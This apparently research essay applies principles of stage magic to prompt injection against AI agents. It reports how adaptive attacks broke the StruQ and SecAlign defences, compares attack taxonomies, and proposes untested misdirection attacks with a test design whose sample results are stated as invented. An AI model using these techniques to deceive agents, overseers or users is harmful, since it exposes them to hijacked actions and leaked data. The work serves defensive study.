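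The research on repetition is more useful as a guide to testing. Ekroll and colleagues found that two tricks with nearly the same success rate on first viewing could differ greatly by the third. Similarly, a defence that stops an attack once may not stop an attacker who keeps trying.

### Attackers who adapt

With agents, the attacker usually benefits from repetition. The model forgets each failed attack, but the attacker can study it and try something else.

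Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, tested two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, against a determined attacker. StruQ separates the user's request from the data with special markers and trains the model to follow only the request. SecAlign trains the model to prefer answers to the user's request over answers to the injected one. Reported attack success rates for both had been near zero, even against GCG, an automated search that adds a string of tokens to the injection and repeatedly adjusts it to try to make the model follow the injection.

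Such a search often fails because it starts too far from a string that works. Training a defence produces a series of saved versions of the model, from the undefended original to the fully defended one. Yang and colleagues first attacked an early version, which was an easier target, then used the successful string as the starting point for attacking a later one, and continued until they reached the last. Attack success rose to as much as 100% against StruQ and 96% against SecAlign.

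Real attackers don't have these saved versions. But someone with the original and the defended model can approximate them by blending the two sets of weights, and Yang and colleagues showed this works too. Some strings also worked on a separately released model with a newer version of SecAlign. The models were small, with at most eight billion parameters in the main tests, and the usual injection was only an instruction to print "Hacked". Other researchers have since broken the same defences with attacks that don't need the saved versions.

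Yang and colleagues take their approach from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the system. By that standard, the results for LaSM and MindGuard are preliminary, because nobody in those experiments designed attacks to get around the defences. The successful strings shifted the model's attention from the user's request towards the injection, which is encouraging for MindGuard, but the search that found them wasn't designed to hide that shift.

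Anthropic's auto-mode test suggests that current models resist ordinary injections much better than these small ones did. None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but if the attempts were independent, that result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%.

Small rates add up when an attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

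1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 0.4% chance of success, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 33% chance of succeeding at least once. At the lowest and highest rates in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, 0.5% and 8.5%, the chances are 39% and more than 99.9%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but real ones aren't. An attack that fails once may keep failing for the same reason, though an attacker who learns from each failure can also do better than these figures suggest.

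## Failures the taxonomy predicts that have not been tested

Most defences respond to attacks already tried. Developers could get ahead of attackers if the science of magic pointed to a method that works on people but that nobody has tried on agents. Security researchers have listed ways to fool a language model, and a few principles of magic are missing from all three lists compared here.

A missing entry only shows where to look. A prediction also needs a variable, a direction and a result that would refute it.

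### Magic and three security taxonomies

*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026) sorts malicious web content by the part of an agent it targets. Three of its six categories target perception, reasoning and memory, which are also the three branches of the taxonomy of misdirection. The others target the agent's actions, groups of interacting agents, and the person overseeing the agent. The paper describes the last two as more theoretical, although The Decoder quotes Franklin as saying that every type of trap has "documented proof-of-concept attacks". Many categories have no standard benchmark.

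The match with magic is weaker than the names suggest. The perception category mostly covers text that an agent reads but a person can't see, such as comments in a web page's code. In one experiment that Franklin and colleagues cite, instructions hidden in a page's code changed models' summaries in 15% to 29% of cases. A magician hides the method from the spectator, but the agent being fooled reads the hidden text.

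Aydin (2025), in *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence*, started from human psychology instead and listed seven weaknesses, called CCS-7, including "attention hijacking" and "cognitive-load overflow". Aydin ran 12,180 trials on seven models, all now outdated. The attention trials presented logically identical scenarios with and without emotional language, then counted the emotional words in the model's answers. They didn't vary how conspicuous anything was. A second paper, *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025), widened the definition of attention hijacking to include salience but relied on the same trials. Aydin measured overload by the length, readability and practical content of the model's answers, so those trials don't show whether overload makes a model overlook a threat either.

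The third list covers jailbreaks. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 students attack a small Italian-English model and sorted the techniques in 1,364 conversations into seven families. One family, "Cognitive Overload & Attention Misalignment", includes distracting instructions and very long prompts. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, so there is no innocent user to deceive.

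The table matches the main principles of magic with the closest entries in each list. A dash means that nothing comes close.

| Principle of magic | Agent traps | CCS-7 | Jailbreak techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing focus elsewhere | – | Attention hijacking | Distracting instructions |
| Choosing a moment of low attention | – | – | – |
| Using up attention | Approval fatigue in people | Cognitive-load overflow | Very long prompts |
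| Planting a false memory | Memory poisoning | Source interference | Claiming the model complied before |
| Giving an innocent reason | Evading a reviewer | – | Harmless-looking context |
| Making every choice lead to one result | – | – | – |

Some of these matches are debatable, but two rows are empty. Memory poisoning involves a delay, since the planted note has no effect until a related request arrives, but that isn't the same as choosing a moment when the agent is less careful. Outcome forces are probably missing because these lists cover ways to change what a model does, not what its user's choices lead to.

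### Deception theory in computer security

Security specialists have borrowed from magic before. In their 1982 book *Cheating and Deception*, J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley treated stage magic as a foundation for studying deception in general. Whaley was a magician. As Almeshekah and Spafford (2014), in *Planning and Integrating Deception into Computer Security Defenses*, explain, Bell and Whaley argued that every deception hides something real and shows something false. There are three ways to do each:

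- *Hiding the real.* Masking makes a thing undetectable, repackaging makes it look like something else, and dazzling confuses the target about which thing is real.
- *Showing the false.* Mimicking copies something that exists, inventing creates something new, and decoying draws attention to something less important.

Existing attacks on agents include examples of the first five. Hidden text is masked from the user, and the restructuring email repackaged an order as routine work. A very long prompt can dazzle a model, forged role tags mimic a trusted speaker, and some injections invent a conversation. Decoying has had less attention. The lookalike icons are closer to mimicking, and none of the experiments used one threat to draw attention away from another.

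Defenders have used decoys for decades, such as honeyfiles, which are planted files with interesting names that raise an alarm when an intruder opens them. Bell helped Yuill, Feer and colleagues write *Deception for Computer Security Defense* (2004), a report on such methods for the US Department of Defense. *Lies We Can See* (2026) used Whaley's six types to classify, but not predict, the deceptions of AI agents in a game with a hidden killer.

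GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, borrowed the same ideas. The Intercept (2014) published leaked GCHQ training slides, and Heilman (2014) noticed that some of the terms came word for word from Bell and Whaley. According to one slide, attention drops at the perceived end of an event and repetition reduces vigilance. Mind Hacks' *A spook’s guide to the psychology of deception* (2014) traced the slide's advice on attention to research on magic and doubted that it would work online, where people can pause, look away or take a screenshot. None of the theories in the slides came from GCHQ's own data, and Mind Hacks recommended quick randomised trials to find out which techniques worked.

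*Understanding scam victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2009) derives seven principles from street scams that Wilson performed on unsuspecting people for the BBC series *The Real Hustle*. According to the distraction principle, people who are absorbed in what interests them don't notice what a hustler is doing. Stajano and Wilson call this fundamental to most magic, but they think "direction" would be a better name than "misdirection" because an audience follows whatever seems most important.

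They argue that the principle also explains why people get around security measures. Administrators at Stajano's university department required users to list the computers they would log in from remotely. Some users entered patterns broad enough to admit almost any computer, because they wanted to reach their files and the rule was in the way. An agent with a narrow task may similarly neglect anything outside it, as the radiology tests suggested.

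The scams are demonstrations rather than experiments, because nobody ran the same scam without the distraction. Television editing also hid some of the failures. During a fake recruitment scam, for example, a woman who helped fraud victims refused to give her details, and the producer left her out of the programme. The series therefore can't show how often a principle works, but it suggests what to test.

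One of its scams is a good model for a decoy. In three-card monte, the player has to follow one card as the operator moves it around. An accomplice bends a corner of the winning card while the operator pretends not to notice. The player now feels sure of winning and bets heavily, but a skilled operator can straighten that card and bend another without the player noticing.

### Five predictions

Each row of the table gives a variable to change, the result that magic predicts, and a result that would count against that prediction. The last column gives a defence that would make sense if the prediction held.

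| What to change | Expected result | Result that would refute it | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent has just finished a job or is partway through one | It lets more out-of-scope requests through after finishing | It lets through the same number or fewer | Require a new request from the user before any further action |
| Whether a subtle threat follows an obvious threat or an equally conspicuous harmless item | It reports the subtle threat less often after the obvious one | It reports the subtle threat equally or more often | Remove the first threat and check the rest in a fresh run |
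| How many harmless requests precede a similar but suspicious one | It questions the suspicious request less often after more harmless ones | The number makes no difference, or more of them make it more careful | Check some requests without showing the earlier ones |
| Whether a stated reason explains an odd action or something else nearby | It questions the action less often when the reason explains it | Both reasons work equally well | Have a reviewer judge the action without seeing the reason |
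| Whether a user approves an action directly or makes choices that all lead to it | The user checks the action less often after choosing | The user checks it equally or more often | Show what every option would do before the user chooses |

Magicians use the term "off-beat" for a moment when the audience's attention is elsewhere. In an example from CREST, a British research centre that studies security threats, an assistant in a bright outfit carries a golden envelope onto the stage while the magician switches decks. The end of a trick could be another off-beat, since the audience may be tired or applauding. An agent does neither, so there is no strong reason to expect it to be less attentive at the end of a task. The closest existing result points slightly the other way. When Zhang and colleagues delayed their pop-ups until after the seventh step, agents clicked them less often, but those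 agents were still in the middle of their tasks.

The prediction about two threats has better support from human research. The Egg Bag trick distracts people with a false secret. Radiologists know a similar problem as satisfaction of search, in which finding one abnormality makes them more likely to miss another. The prediction therefore follows from medicine as well as from magic. An agent might instead show the opposite result, because one obvious threat could make it suspicious of everything that follows. An experimenter would have to count only runs in which the agent reached the second threat, since an agent that abandons the task earlier has no chance to miss it.

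Repetition is harder to interpret. In Aydin's trials, ten turns of biased information produced an average drift in opinion close to zero, but that information was slanted from the start, whereas a magician repeats something harmless. Jailbreakers also repeat requests, but they repeat the harmful one. An agent that has approved ten requests might approve the eleventh because it is copying its earlier answers, rather than because it has become less vigilant. An experimenter could test for this by removing the ten earlier answers and leaving only the requests. If the effect disappeared, copying would be the better explanation.

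Researchers have already partly tested the broad claim that giving a reason helps an attack. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried persuasion techniques on web agents in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*. The attacks worked on 25% of tasks on average, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1, and small changes to the interface or context often doubled their success. The untested prediction in the table is narrower. A magician's ruse explains one particular movement, so the content of the explanation should matter. There is some evidence against this, because absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones when Ye and colleagues gave models arguments that imitated the models' own reasoning. A reason from an outside source might work differently, but this prediction is the least likely of the five to hold.

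The prediction about choosing concerns the user, because an outcome force needs someone who feels responsible for the result. A compromised agent could ask its user two harmless-looking questions about how to send a file, then send it to the same place whatever the answers. If the questions make the user feel more responsible for the result, as equivoque did in the experiment with Paris, the user might not check the address. Franklin and colleagues call attacks on the overseer through the agent "largely unexplored", and the security lists don't include this method, so the study of forcing contributes more here than elsewhere. However, CREST cautions that performers aim to change how an audience makes sense of events, not how it behaves, so users might feel in control and still check the address.

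Each defence needs its own experiment too, because sensible advice can make a model worse. Aydin measured the effect of a warning to think first and always verify with

η = 1 − (error rate with the warning / error rate without it)

The warning's effect, η, is positive when the warning helps. When the context contained false claims about cryptography and other subjects, GPT-4.1-nano repeated them 56.7% of the time without the warning and 78.7% with it, so η was 1 − 78.7/56.7, or about −0.39. The warning backfired on six of the seven models in this test. In a separate trial with 151 people, those who had a three-minute lesson based on the same advice scored 65.3% on security decisions, compared with 57.4% for those who hadn't. Advice that helps people can therefore fail on models even when both seem to have the same weakness.

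### An experiment on finished tasks

In a test of the prediction about finished jobs, a simple effect of position could easily look like misdirection. Suppose an agent has to check a queue of invoices in a closed test system, and its instructions say to ask the user before doing anything other than checking invoices. After some of the invoices, a tool result contains a request to create an empty file in a folder that exists only for the test. This marker action is harmless, but if the agent does it without asking, the experimenter knows that the agent let an out-of-scope request through.

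The obvious experiment, putting the note after the fourth invoice in some runs and after the last invoice in others, would also change how much text comes before the note. Models can use information differently depending on where it appears in a long input, and Franklin and colleagues cite research in which models did worst with information in the middle. A higher failure rate at the end of the task might therefore reflect only the note's position in the input.

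A better design keeps the note at the same token and changes only a status line just before it. The agent has already checked the same eight invoices in every run. The status line then describes one of three situations:

- *Partway.* The agent has checked 8 of the 12 invoices in a batch.
- *Between batches.* The agent has finished a batch of 8, and a batch of 4 comes next.
- *Finished.* The agent has checked all 8 invoices, and there are no more.

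The three status lines have the same number of tokens, and the note is always the last thing the agent reads before it acts. In the first two situations, the agent has done the same work and has four invoices left, so the only difference is whether something seems to have ended. The third situation is included because an agent with nothing left to do might follow the note only because no other request remains.

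To measure the effect of position separately, the experimenter adds 8,000 tokens of old, irrelevant messages to the start of half the runs. This moves the note from token 4,000 to token 12,000 without changing the job.

The experiment also needs two checks. First, the experimenter runs each task without the note to see how often the agent creates the file anyway. *AgentLSD* (2026) uses this kind of matched comparison to test security agents, and also verifies that each trap reaches the channel where the agent should find it. Second, the experimenter asks the agent in separate runs how much work remains. This serves the same purpose as the real transfers in the monkey experiments, because an agent that doesn't recognise the end of a batch can't become less careful when it gets there.

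The results might look like this. All the numbers are invented. Each cell represents 400 runs, ten on each of 40 sets of invoices.

| Situation | File created without asking, note at token 4,000 | File created without asking, note at token 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Partway | 40 (10%) | 56 (14%) |
| Between batches | 72 (18%) | 88 (22%) |
| Finished | 100 (25%) | 116 (29%) |

Moving the note to the later position adds four percentage points in every row. That is the plain position effect, and it has nothing to do with magic. The prediction depends on comparing the first two rows within a column:

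effect of an apparent ending = rate between batches − rate partway

The difference is 8 points at either position. Combining the positions gives 160 of 800 runs between batches (20%) and 96 of 800 partway (12%). If the runs were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.6 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it. The true margin is somewhat wider because runs on the same set of invoices tend to resemble one another.

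Other explanations predict different tables. If only position mattered, the two columns would differ but all three rows would be the same. If agents followed the note only when they had nothing else to do, the first two rows would match and the third would be higher. The experimenter should also decide beforehand what size of effect is too small to matter. With a limit of five percentage points, a result of 12% in both of the first two situations would refute the prediction, because its margin of error would be only about 3.2 points either way.

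Even the invented result has another possible explanation. New instructions usually arrive between jobs, so the agent may have mistaken the note for its next assignment. In that case, it would have misjudged the note's authority while checking as carefully as before. A second version of the experiment could replace the note with a payment record whose total is wrong, which the agent is supposed to report. If the agent missed more of these errors between batches, it would be checking less carefully at that point. If it caught just as many, the first result probably came from its readiness to accept new instructions. The choice of defence depends on which explanation is right, because requiring a new request from the user would stop an agent from acting on a stranger's note but wouldn't help it notice a wrong total.
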